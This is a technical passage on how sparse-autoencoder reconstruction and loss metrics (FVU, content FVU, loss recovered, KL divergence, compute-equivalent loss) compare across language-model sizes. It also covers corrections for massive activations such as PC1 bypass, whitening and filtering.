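This definition divides the squared error by the activation's squared length instead of its squared distance from the mean. Averaged over tokens, squared length equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean activation, so this divisor is at least as large as the usual one. If those two parts were equal, an SAE with an FVU of 40% would have an explained variance of about 80% instead of the usual 60%.

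Researchers working with chat models also have to decide whether to include the formatting tokens that begin every conversation. When Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, they left out the tokens that introduce the user's message because these are identical in every document and have activation vectors with much larger norms.

### Qwen-Scope at layer 18

Excluding special tokens would not be enough for a model like Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without them. *Qwen-Scope* instead removes activations with extremely large norms from its training data. Because *Qwen-Scope* gives no cutoff, Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the results for k = 50 with the lowest cutoff, which removes about 0.8% of tokens.

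| Layer | FVU, all tokens (%) | FVU, filtered (%) | Ratio, all tokens | Ratio, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 102.1 | 24.0 | 175 | 1.03 |
| 18 | 22.5 | 32.9 | 92 | 1.02 |
| 30 | 7.4 | 28.4 | 4.0 | 1.09 |

At layer 18, FVU gets worse when the long activations are removed, even though the SAE reconstructs them badly. To see why, set the total variance to 100, so that the total squared error is 22.5. PC1 holds 99.1% of the variance before filtering and 2.5% afterwards. This limits how much variance and error the ordinary tokens can contribute:

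| Tokens at layer 18 | Share of tokens (%) | Variance | Squared error | Error ÷ variance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely long activations | 0.8 | about 99.1 | about 22.2 | 22 |
| All others | 99.2 | about 0.9 | about 0.3 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

The unfiltered score therefore depends almost entirely on 0.8% of the tokens. On the other 99.2%, the SAE leaves about a third of the variance unexplained.

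The ratio of 92 also has a different cause from the high ratios of Delisle and Tan's own SAEs, which reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. Here about 17% of the error lies along PC1 and the other 83% lies outside it, where there is very little variance to divide by, so content FVU on all tokens is 2,077%. After filtering, content FVU is 33.7%, close to the total FVU of 32.9%.

Filtering also changes which layer looks best. Across all tokens, the SAEs seem to improve steadily with depth, from an FVU of 102% to 7%. After filtering, layer 7 has the lowest error and layer 18 the highest. The choice of cutoff makes no difference at layers 7 and 18, but at layer 30 a cutoff of 20 times the median removes no tokens, so FVU stays at 7.4%.

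Filtering could also distort comparisons between model sizes within the release. The Qwen team found these extremely long activations most often in the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, especially at the first token, so the same rule would remove more tokens from those models than from others.

### Comparing published figures

Published explained-variance figures for models of different sizes are comparable only if they use the same tokens, context length, input scaling and formula. The formulas must also agree on whether to average ratios or divide totals. Multiplying by a fixed factor can't correct a mismatch, because dropping the first token changes FVU enormously in Llama but much less in Pythia.

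Rescoring the SAEs on a common set of texts is safer. The original evaluations often can't be repeated exactly. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the training text of Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope as proprietary, and the two Gemma projects drew their evaluation text from the same source as their training text. Llama Scope used SlimPajama, a public dataset.

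Matching the conventions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. McDougall and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope 2 with the same scaling and data format as the first release, using 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens without special tokens. Delisle and Tan's tests also treated the two releases alike. The Gemma-2-2B SAE compared earlier with its 9B counterpart had an FVU of 20.6%. An SAE of the same width near the middle of the smaller Gemma 3 1B had an FVU of 12.4%, with 61 active features instead of 82.

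The smaller model's SAE has a slightly worse content FVU, at 27.4% compared with 25.7%, even though it looks much better. The ratio of 2.2 at that layer of Gemma 3 1B implies that PC1 still holds about 55% of the variance after the special tokens are removed, compared with about 20% in Gemma-2-2B.

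## Do scores based on the model's loss compare fairly across sizes?

Scores based on the model's loss don't use the variance of the activations, so massive activations can't inflate them as they inflate R². But these scores don't compare fairly across sizes either. Loss recovered and the relative loss increase both divide by quantities that change as models improve, and they can favour opposite models for the same damage. The plain loss increase has no divisor, but a stronger model needs much more training to make up the same increase. Converting the increase to training compute accounts for this, but the result depends on a curve relating loss to compute, which is hard to fit precisely.

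### How a badly damaged model scores 91%

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, an SAE raises it to 3, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 13. Loss recovered is

1 − (3 − 2)/(13 − 2) = 91%

Yet the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token has fallen from 13.5% to 5.0%.

Setting the activation to zero (zero ablation) gives this model a loss of 13 nats, which is worse than guessing. A model that gave the same probability to each of 50,000 possible tokens would have a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats. Zero ablation therefore makes the model confidently wrong, and part of an SAE's score comes just from avoiding this error.

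Zero ablation is still a common baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which tests SAEs with fewer learned weights, runs each model three times on 1,000 short sequences, once intact, once with activations set to zero and once with the SAE's reconstruction of them. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, one set of SAEs recovers about 92% to 98% of the loss, while the average number of active features ranges from about 400 to 2,000. The unrecovered share varies more than threefold, from 2.4% to 8.1%, even though the scores look similar.

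Publishing the underlying losses avoids some of the confusion. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* lists the intact model's loss, the loss with the SAE inserted and the loss with activations set to zero next to each percentage, so readers can work out the loss increase. *Llama Scope* reports only the raw loss increase.

### Zeros, means or compute?

Interpretability researchers debated the zero-ablation baseline on forums in 2024. Critics argued that zero ablation destroys a model's predictions so badly that GPT-2 would probably "recover" 90% of GPT-4's loss, despite having a tiny fraction of its abilities. They proposed measuring how much compute it would take to train a model to the same loss as the damaged model.

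Researchers who used zero ablation largely agreed that it was a weak baseline. They kept it because earlier work had used it and because it is easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires choosing the texts to average over. Some preferred mean ablation for the residual stream, where zero ablation does the most damage. They also pointed out that the choice of baseline can't change the ranking of two SAEs at the same site in the same model, since both scores have the same divisor.

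There were two objections to using compute. The first was that calculating it requires the losses of weaker language models as well as the SAE. The second was that it varies between sites, since replacing one attention block's output usually harms a model much less than replacing the residual stream. Critics of these objections replied that small models need little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. The critics also considered the differences between sites real, because some sites carry more important information than others. Both sides accepted that fitting the curve was difficult.

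As with FVU, the point about rankings holds only for SAEs on the same model.

### Looking for the least harmful constant

Replacing an activation with zeros or with its mean removes what the activation conveyed about the text, but it can also insert misleading information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing causes later layers to treat the text as a different one or to receive contradictory signals. Only the effect of deletion shows how much the original information mattered.

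Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least damage. Any additional damage from zeros or the mean must come from spoofing. They tested the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to supply the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros and 33.0% as much as the mean.

If the 11.1% also applied to the whole residual stream, deleting the activation in the opening example would add 1.2 nats instead of 11, and loss recovered would drop from 91% to 18%. The true effect is probably smaller. When every token has the same vector at some layer, the later layers have no information about the text and can at best predict each token according to its overall frequency. If this gave an illustrative loss of 7 nats, loss recovered would be 80%.

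A baseline like this would suit comparisons across sizes better than zeros, because it depends on the text and the tokenizer (the rule for dividing text into tokens), not on how an unusual input affects a particular model. But the gap between the baseline and the intact loss would still widen as models improve, so the problem would remain.

Zeroing the residual stream may do extra damage by disrupting attention sinks, because it removes the massive activations that usually create them. In Qwen-2.5-7B, fixing PC1 alone at its mean raised the loss by 5.9 nats, as described earlier. If zeroing the whole activation raised the loss from 2.6 to 13, fixing PC1 would account for more than half as much damage. In Gemma-2-2B, fixing PC1 added only 0.2 nats.

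This suggests that a tool could get much of its score in Qwen by restoring a single direction that carries little information about the text. This is an inference rather than a measurement. Restoring PC1 to an otherwise empty activation may lower the loss less than removing it from an intact one raises it.

### The same damage in a smaller and a larger model

Suppose an SAE adds 0.2 nats to the loss of both a smaller and a larger model, and zeroing the activation gives a loss of 12 in both.

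| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact loss | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Loss with the SAE | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Loss with zeros | 12 | 12 |
| Loss recovered | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| One minus the relative loss increase | 95.6% | 92.0% |

Loss recovered favours the larger model because its intact loss is further from 12, which makes the divisor 9.5 instead of 7.5. Obiohagwu's loss score divides by the model's own loss, which favours the smaller model because 4.5 is larger than 2.5. The SAEs add the same amount to the loss in both models, so neither difference comes from the SAEs.

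The loss with zeros varies between models, which can raise or lower the score. In the extreme case of a model with random weights, the divisor is nearly zero, because the model predicts badly whether or not its activations are intact. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) plotted loss recovered for trained and randomized Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They warn that the score makes sense only for the trained models for this reason.

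### Loss increases from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

Delisle and Tan measured the plain loss increase for one SAE per model, using 256 text sequences. The next table compares this increase with both normalized scores and with the content FVU from the earlier comparison. The loss-recovered column assumes a loss of 12 when activations are replaced with zeros, so it only illustrates the effect of a shared baseline.

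| Model | Intact loss | Loss increase (nats) | Relative loss increase (%) | Loss recovered, assumed baseline (%) | Content FVU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 3.9 | 97.6 | 11.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 4.0 | 98.0 | 14.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 3.4 | 98.8 | 22.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 8.0 | 97.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 2.9 | 99.0 | 20.8 |
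| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 2.8 | 99.1 | 21.7 |

From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, the loss increase falls by 38% while content FVU doubles, so the SAEs get better by the first measure and worse by the second. From 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, they get worse by both measures, as the loss increase more than doubles and content FVU rises by a quarter. The choice of divisor also affects how the models rank, since the 160M model has a smaller loss increase than the 70M model but a slightly larger relative one.

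Ordinary FVU follows the loss increase more closely than content FVU does. Like the loss increase, it falls up to 1.4 billion parameters and then rises. This could be a reasonable argument for FVU, since the model does use PC1 and a good score should include it, but the agreement does not hold across model families. FVU is 180 times lower in Qwen-2.5-7B than in Gemma-2-9B (0.04% against 6.7%), yet the SAE increases the loss more in Qwen (0.115 nats against 0.080).

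Part of the disagreement may come from the layers after the SAE. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) points out that later layers can greatly amplify a small reconstruction error. To separate the initial error from its growth, it proposes comparing the model's activations with and without the SAE's reconstruction one or more layers later. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, two layers follow the SAE in Pythia-70M and 15 follow it in Pythia-6.9B, so the larger model has more layers that could amplify or correct an error.

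### Why 0.1 nats costs more in a stronger model

Raising a model's loss by 0.1 nats always lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 10%, so in that sense a nat is the same unit in every model. But as a model's loss falls, each further improvement takes more training. The same 0.1-nat increase therefore cancels the gains from a much larger share of a strong model's training than of a weak one's.

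Compute-equivalent loss puts a number on this:

1. Measure the model's loss on some text, with and without the SAE.
2. Find how loss on that text falls with training compute in comparable models.
3. Read off the compute that corresponds to each of the two losses.
4. Divide the compute for the damaged model by the compute for the intact one.

Gao and colleagues used this measure to get the 10% figure for GPT-4 mentioned earlier. It is still the best-known figure of this kind, although GPT-4 is now an old model.

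The Pythia measurements allow a rough conversion from loss to training compute without a fitted curve. With the SAE, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 2.967 + 0.238 = 3.205, slightly worse than the intact Pythia-1.4B at 3.190. The developers trained all the Pythia models on the same number of tokens, so training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The SAE therefore leaves Pythia-6.9B performing like a model trained with about a fifth of the compute.

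For the other sizes, one can interpolate between the intact losses on the logarithm of the parameter count:

| Model | Loss increase (nats) | Equivalent share of training compute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.159 | 80 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 74 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 19 |

Between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the loss increase falls by a third, but the equivalent share of compute also falls, from 80% to 74%. By this measure the SAE on the larger model is slightly worse, which agrees with content FVU. The difference is small, and the interpolation is crude. The interpolation probably overestimates the share more for the 1.4B model, because loss falls more steeply among small models and the nearest smaller model in the table has only 160 million parameters. The sharp drop in the share at 6.9 billion parameters is much clearer, though undertraining of the largest SAE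 could explain some of it.

### Working through a scaling curve

When there are no suitable smaller models to compare with, researchers need a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and training data. The usual form comes from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind released in 2022. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the results of 240 of its developers' training runs from a published chart and fitted

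L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the irreducible loss, which scaling cannot reduce. The other terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that about 20 training tokens per parameter is optimal. For a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, the two shrinking terms are 0.160 and 0.153, so the predicted loss is 2.13. If an SAE adds 0.1 nats, the loss becomes 2.23, which the formula gives for a model with 4.6 billion parameters.

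Training compute is approximately proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of training tokens, D. At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, D is proportional to N, so compute is proportional to N². The damaged model is therefore equivalent to one trained with (4.6/10)², or 21%, of the original compute.

For a model with 100 million parameters, the formula predicts a loss of 3.44. Adding 0.1 nats gives the loss of an 85-million-parameter model, which uses 28% less compute. For the large model, the same increase in loss corresponds to a 79% reduction in compute.

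### How much the answer depends on the curve

The result becomes very sensitive to the irreducible loss as a model's loss approaches it. The Chinchilla team estimated the irreducible loss at 1.69, but Besiroglu and colleagues showed that the team's fitting procedure had stopped too early, and estimated it at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fitted 217 of the smaller training runs and got 1.91.

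Each row below starts from a different intact loss, adds 0.1 nats, and gives the equivalent share of compute under each fit, again with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Intact loss | Original fit, floor 1.69 (%) | Besiroglu and colleagues, floor 1.82 (%) | 2026 fit, floor 1.91 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.44 | 70 | 72 | 73 |
| 2.13 | 26 | 21 | 15 |
| 1.95 | 12 | 4 | 0.2 |

The fits give nearly the same compute-equivalent figure for the weak model. For the strongest model, the figures differ by a factor of more than 50, so a single figure would mean little.

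Even curves fitted to the same data can give different estimates. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs. For each set, they searched for curves that fitted the data at least as well as the standard method's curve, then extended them to 300 times the largest training compute. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Poor optimization explained some of this difference. But in a synthetic example, the estimates from two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

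This problem mostly arises with extrapolation. An SAE normally makes a model worse, so the equivalent model is weaker than the original and may lie within the range of models that researchers have already trained. Developers with a full series of models can then interpolate, as in the Pythia example, but outsiders studying a single large model often can't.

The curve must also match the training data and the test text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) uses a separate irreducible loss for each combination of the two. Putting a loss measured on Wikipedia into a curve fitted to a different mixture of text can therefore give a meaningless answer. The formula above shows how the conversion works, but it can't convert the Pythia losses.

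Researchers also disagree about how much a large loss of compute matters. Some argue that an SAE can be useful for monitoring a model or explaining a narrow task without preserving the model's performance on all text. Others reply that an SAE that loses so much compute has probably missed the variables the model computes with, so explanations based on its features may fail on new inputs. Compute-equivalent loss can't settle this dispute because it measures overall performance, not the quality of explanations.

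Scaling curves can also be used to study models that are interpretable by design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) fits them to models with a built-in module for human-readable concepts, to find out how much the module reduces performance. These curves describe the interpretable models themselves, so there is no need to convert the damage from an added tool.

### Equal loss with different predictions

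Two models can have the same loss and still behave differently. Suppose the correct next token is A, and both the intact model and the model with the SAE give it a probability of 20%. The intact model gives 70% to B and 10% to C, while the model with the SAE gives 10% to B and 70% to C. The loss on this token is the same, so every score based on loss would be perfect, even though the most likely token has changed from B to C.

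The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) ln[P(t)/Q(t)]

The sum runs over all possible tokens t. P is the intact model's distribution, and Q is the distribution with the SAE in place. The divergence equals the average increase in loss if the next token were drawn from the intact model's predictions. In the example, it is 0.7 ln 7 − 0.1 ln 7, or 1.17 nats. It is zero when Q equals P and is never negative.

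The loss increase can be negative, as in *ScopeSAE*, where models predict text better with the SAE than without it. Compute-equivalent loss would then be above 100%. But the SAE has 4.5 times the KL divergence of an ordinary TopK SAE and a higher normalized reconstruction error (0.24 compared with 0.13). *ScopeSAE* attributes the higher error to the SAE leaving out the part of the activation that doesn't help prediction, and the higher divergence to the sharper predictions that result. It doesn't treat either as a sign of a worse reconstruction. Still, a large change in the model's predictions is a disadvantage for studying the original model, even if the predictions become more accurate.

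Within one model, KL divergence often leads to the same conclusions as other metrics. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence and the increase in loss both follow a smooth power law in the squared error when the dictionary grows but the number of active features, k, stays fixed. This relationship can fail to hold when k changes after training.

Researchers often normalize KL divergence by zero ablation, which brings back the problem with loss recovered. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines the score as

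KL score = 1 − KL(P ‖ Q) / KL(P ‖ Q₀)

where Q₀ is the distribution after the activation has been set to zero. Karvonen and colleagues use a similar score but swap the two distributions inside each divergence. This can change the result: between a 50–50 prediction and a 90–10 one, the divergence is 0.51 nats in one direction and 0.37 in the other.

Karvonen and colleagues also give a clear example of the divisor's effect, comparing SAEs on the trained Pythia-1B with SAEs on a randomly initialized version. The trained model's SAEs had the better KL score even though they changed the predictions more, as measured by KL divergence. A random model's predictions contain so little information that even deleting the activation changes them only slightly. Karvonen and colleagues caution that they designed their metrics for comparing SAEs on the same model.

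The unnormalized KL divergence avoids this divisor, but it may still mean different things at different sizes. A strong model could lose most of its sophisticated computation and still predict common tokens almost as before. The same divergence might then reflect a greater loss of internal structure in a large model than in a small one. This is plausible but hard to test without an independent measure of that structure.

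### Random errors of the same size

Another approach is to compare an SAE's error with a random error of equal length in the same model. Both errors pass through the same later layers and affect the same predictions, so the ratio of their effects partly cancels differences between models in sensitivity and loss.

In 2024, interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 by replacing residual stream activations, over about 2 million tokens, with random points at the same distance from the original as the SAE's reconstruction. The reconstruction increased KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer. The gap remained when Gurnee changed the activation at only one token per text, so it didn't come from errors accumulating across tokens. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

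These results seemed to show that SAEs make unusually harmful errors. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the gap but traced much of it to the kind of random error used for comparison. An error in a completely random direction is spread evenly over all directions, including many in which real activations hardly vary. Such errors may do little harm because the model makes little use of those directions.

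Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used the difference between the two vectors in each pair as the direction of the error. They also tried the difference between two real activations. Errors in these directions usually did about as much damage as the SAE's errors, and the match was very close at layer 6. Other layers varied considerably, so the better baseline doesn't fully explain the damage the SAE's errors do.

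Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's predictions rather than copy its activations. These SAEs make large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little. When the researchers extended the errors in the same direction, the damage stayed low up to an error length of about 50 and then rose steeply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. The ratio of damage therefore depends on the error's size as well as its direction, which complicates comparisons between SAEs with different reconstruction errors.

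Gurnee tested only GPT-2, as did Lee and Heimersheim, so their results don't show how the ratio changes with model size. Massive activations could also distort this test. In a model where PC1 dominates, random vectors with the same covariance as the activations differ mostly along PC1. But Delisle and Tan found that less than 0.3% of their SAEs' total error lies in that direction. For such models, differences between pairs of real activations, excluding massive-activation tokens, would make a fairer baseline.

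## Can reconstruction error be corrected so that model sizes are comparable?

Researchers can remove the distortion that a dominant direction causes, but no correction so far makes reconstruction error fully comparable across model sizes. The easiest option is to report content FVU, which excludes PC1. Other proposals change how the SAE is trained or which errors count most, and researchers have mostly tried these on one model size per family.

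### How many components to remove

Content FVU needs no retraining. Delisle and Tan estimated PC1 from 50,000 activations, which takes one matrix decomposition per model and layer. The score no longer depends on how much of the variance PC1 explains, but it still depends on k, dictionary width and training length.

Content FVU also ignores error along PC1. An SAE that always output the average value along PC1 could have a perfect content FVU, even though that substitution badly damages Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions, as described earlier. Researchers should therefore report the error along PC1 separately.

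Removing one component is not enough if a model has two dominant directions. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the first two components perfectly and leave 20% of the remaining variance unexplained:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along PC1 | 90 | 60 |
| Variance along PC2 | 1 | 35 |
| Variance along all others | 9 | 5 |
| Squared error | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| FVU (%) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| FVU without PC1 (%) | 18 | 2.5 |
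| FVU without PC1 and PC2 (%) | 20 | 20 |

Removing only PC1 makes the comparison worse here, because Model B's error now looks seven times smaller than Model A's.

Massive activations usually lie close to a single direction. At layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC2 holds only 0.7% of the variance. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on this layer after removing up to 50 components, and checked how many of the 50 most important features recurred in a second training run. Removing PC1 raised the share that recurred from 4% to 86%, and removing more components gave between 74% and 90%, so PC1 caused nearly all of the problem in this model.

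Every simple rule for choosing the number of components to remove has a weakness, although a fixed rule sounds fairer than a judgment for each model. For example, a rule that removes components until 90% of the variance is gone would remove only one in Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-9B, PC1 holds only 69% of the variance, so the same rule would also remove many directions that the SAE is supposed to explain.

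Another rule would keep removing the largest component as long as it holds more than 10% of the remaining variance. At layer 3 of Pythia-160M, PC2 holds 11.1% of the variance left after PC1 is removed, so the rule removes it too. At layer 6, PC2 holds 9.1%, so it stays. The rule would remove a different number of components from two layers that hardly differ.

Removing extra components can also hide errors that matter to the model. Deleting PC2 raised the loss by 0.29 nats in GPT-2 and 0.15 in Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it by 0.09 in Gemma-2-9B. A sensible compromise is to report the score after removing zero, one, two, five and ten components. If the larger model scores worse at every setting except zero, the exact number removed doesn't affect the comparison.

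Even the right number of components may not remove the whole effect of massive activations, because the tokens that carry them can also vary in other directions. In the image model DINOv2-base, content FVU rose from 34.3% to 42.9% with the 50-neuron register intervention described earlier. The intervention changes the activations, so the two figures aren't for quite the same task, but the long activations had probably been making the content error look smaller too.

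*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead splits the error into linear and nonlinear parts. It adds the best linear function of the activation to the SAE's output, and the variance still unexplained is the nonlinear part. At middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, this part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. The split may help explain why an SAE fails, but it doesn't correct for model size, since the divisor is still the total variance.

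### Training with PC1 removed and added back

An SAE trained in the ordinary way has to use some of its features to reconstruct PC1. Delisle and Tan's method, PC1 bypass, avoids this in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation μ and the component along PC1, which is (v₁ᵀ(x − μ))v₁, where v₁ is PC1's direction.
2. Train the SAE to reconstruct what remains.
3. Add the mean and the original PC1 component back to the SAE's output before passing it to the model.

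The last step preserves the signal that the model's attention sinks depend on. This requires a new SAE and one extra number per token.

| Model | Content FVU, standard (%) | Content FVU, bypass (%) | Loss increase, standard (nats) | Loss increase, bypass (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 11.3 | 11.2 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-160M | 14.9 | 14.7 | 0.159 | 0.147 |
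| Pythia-1.4B | 22.7 | 22.3 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28.4 | 27.8 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5 | 24.3 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0 | 21.8 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.8 | 20.6 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7 | 21.5 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Content error falls by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. The loss increase falls by 44% in Qwen and by at most 11% elsewhere.

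The bypass SAE has the PC1 coefficient in addition to its 64 active features, and this extra number could account for part of the gain. Delisle and Tan therefore trained SAEs with 63 active features plus the coefficient. These kept 99.4% of the improvement in Qwen, 80% in Pythia-1.4B, 75% in GPT-2 and 68% in Gemma-2-2B, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the extra number. In DINOv2-base, bypassing a random direction instead of PC1 brought no improvement.

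Qwen benefits most because its standard SAE wastes features on nearly every token. On long activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen all use about 63 of their 64 active features on directions partly aligned with PC1. On ordinary tokens, the number drops to about three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia, but only to 27 in Qwen.

The 33.9% figure overstates the benefit for ordinary text. About two thirds of Qwen's improvement comes from the 1.9% of tokens with very long activations. On the other tokens, squared error falls by 15%.

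Bypass improves the SAE but doesn't make ordinary FVU comparable across model sizes. With bypass, FVU still falls from 2.0% on Pythia-70M to 0.8% on Pythia-1.4B while content FVU doubles, much as with standard training. Researchers who use bypass therefore still need to report content FVU.

Within Pythia, the share of the loss increase that is removed grows with model size, from 0.6% at 70 million parameters to 10.6% at 6.9 billion. Standard training may therefore put larger Pythia models at a slight disadvantage. In Gemma 2, the share is smaller for larger models. These loss figures come from only one SAE per model.

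### Whitening every direction

Whitening rescales activations so that every principal component has the same variance. If λᵢ is the variance along component i and rᵢ is the fraction of it that the SAE leaves unexplained, then

FVU = Σ λᵢrᵢ / Σ λᵢ

Whitened FVU = (1/d) Σ rᵢ

Unlike ordinary FVU, whitened FVU gives all d directions the same weight, so there is no need to choose how many to remove. Applying the same invertible linear transformation to the activations and the reconstructions also leaves it unchanged.

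Whitening gives directions with almost no variance, some of which may be noise, as much weight as any other. Suppose the useful content of two models lies in 100 directions, and each model's SAE reconstructs those perfectly and misses the rest. The whitened FVU is 80% for a model with 512 coordinates and 98% for one with 4,096. The wider model's SAE scores worse even though both SAEs capture everything useful.

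Adding a small constant ε to each variance before dividing limits this effect. Delisle and Tan set ε to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance, so the amount of whitening depends on how dominant PC1 is. If the variance outside PC1 were spread evenly, each of those directions would have 56% of full whitened variance in Gemma-2-2B but only 0.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Qwen, whitening would mainly shrink the few largest components. The same formula would therefore correct the two models quite differently.

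In most experiments so far, researchers use whitening only for training and undo it before measuring the error. In Qwen, Delisle and Tan's whitened SAE had 39.4% less content error than the standard one, slightly better than the 37.6% reduction from bypass with the same number of coefficients. But its total error was 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. About three quarters of that error must lie along PC1, where the standard SAE has almost none.

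The model's loss was nevertheless 0.04 nats lower with the whitened SAE than with the standard one. Ranking the two by total FVU would therefore favor the standard SAE, even though the model's loss is higher with it. Whitening made little difference to content error in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, with changes ranging from a 1.6% fall to a 1.2% rise.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening at middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens, a hundred times as many as Delisle and Tan used. The table gives results for TopK SAEs, averaged over both models, two dictionary widths and two sparsity levels.

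| Measure | Standard | Whitened |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Accuracy of the best single feature at recognizing a concept | 0.754 | 0.809 |

The unrecovered loss more than triples, from 1.0% to 3.2%, though Sarawatula and Klindt describe the drop in reconstruction quality as modest. They suggest that the SAE may be using part of its capacity for noisy directions. The better concept recognition is a reason to consider whitening for interpretability, but it doesn't make reconstruction scores comparable. They also averaged the results from their two models, so the results don't show how the effect changes with size.

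Whitening is harder to estimate in larger models. Sarawatula and Klindt used about 27 activations per coordinate for Pythia-160M and 14 for Gemma-2-2B. With few samples, estimates of the smallest variances are the least reliable relative to their size, and whitening divides by them.

### Training without long activations

Leaving long activations out of the evaluation makes the score less sensitive to them, but if they are also left out of training, the SAE never learns to reconstruct them. Delisle and Tan removed training activations whose distance from the mean was more than ten times the median, then tested the SAEs on all tokens and on only those below the cutoff.

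| Model | FVU on all tokens, standard (%) | FVU on all tokens, filtered training (%) | Rise in loss from filtering (nats) | Content FVU below cutoff, standard (%) | Content FVU below cutoff, filtered training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.43 | 353 | 1.21 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 8.0 | 0.31 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04 | 31.5 | 0.36 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.4 | 644 | 0.73 | 19.8 | 19.5 |

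On GPT-2, the SAE's squared error is 3.5 times the variance, so it does much worse than always outputting the mean. On Pythia, the SAE's content FVU on all tokens is 185%, even though its FVU is only 8%, and the model's loss rises by 0.31 nats compared with standard training.

There is little benefit on ordinary tokens. Content error below the cutoff falls by at most 1.5% in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, and rises by 23% in Qwen. Bypass does about as well on these tokens in the first three models and much better in Qwen, and it still works on the long activations.

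Researchers who use a filtered SAE could leave the long activations unchanged and replace only the others. The score would then cover only ordinary tokens, and comparisons across model sizes would be valid only if the cutoff removed equivalent tokens from each model.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the loss

The corrections so far adjust for the shape of the activations. A more direct approach is to count an error according to how much it changes the model's loss. Let δ = x̂ − x be the reconstruction error and g the gradient, the vector that gives the loss's rate of change along each coordinate of x. For a small error,

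L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ

The term gᵀδ is positive if the error raises the loss and negative if it lowers it, so averaging it over tokens can hide large effects. If an error raises the loss by 0.2 on one token and lowers it by 0.2 on another, the average is zero. *Task-Aware Hybrid QUBO Optimization for Structured Neural Network Pruning* (2026) describes the same cancellation when researchers use gradients to decide which parts of a network to delete.

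Obiohagwu, posting as mongoobi (2026), in *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?*, proposed squaring the term before averaging:

Sensitivity-weighted distortion = average of (gᵀδ)²

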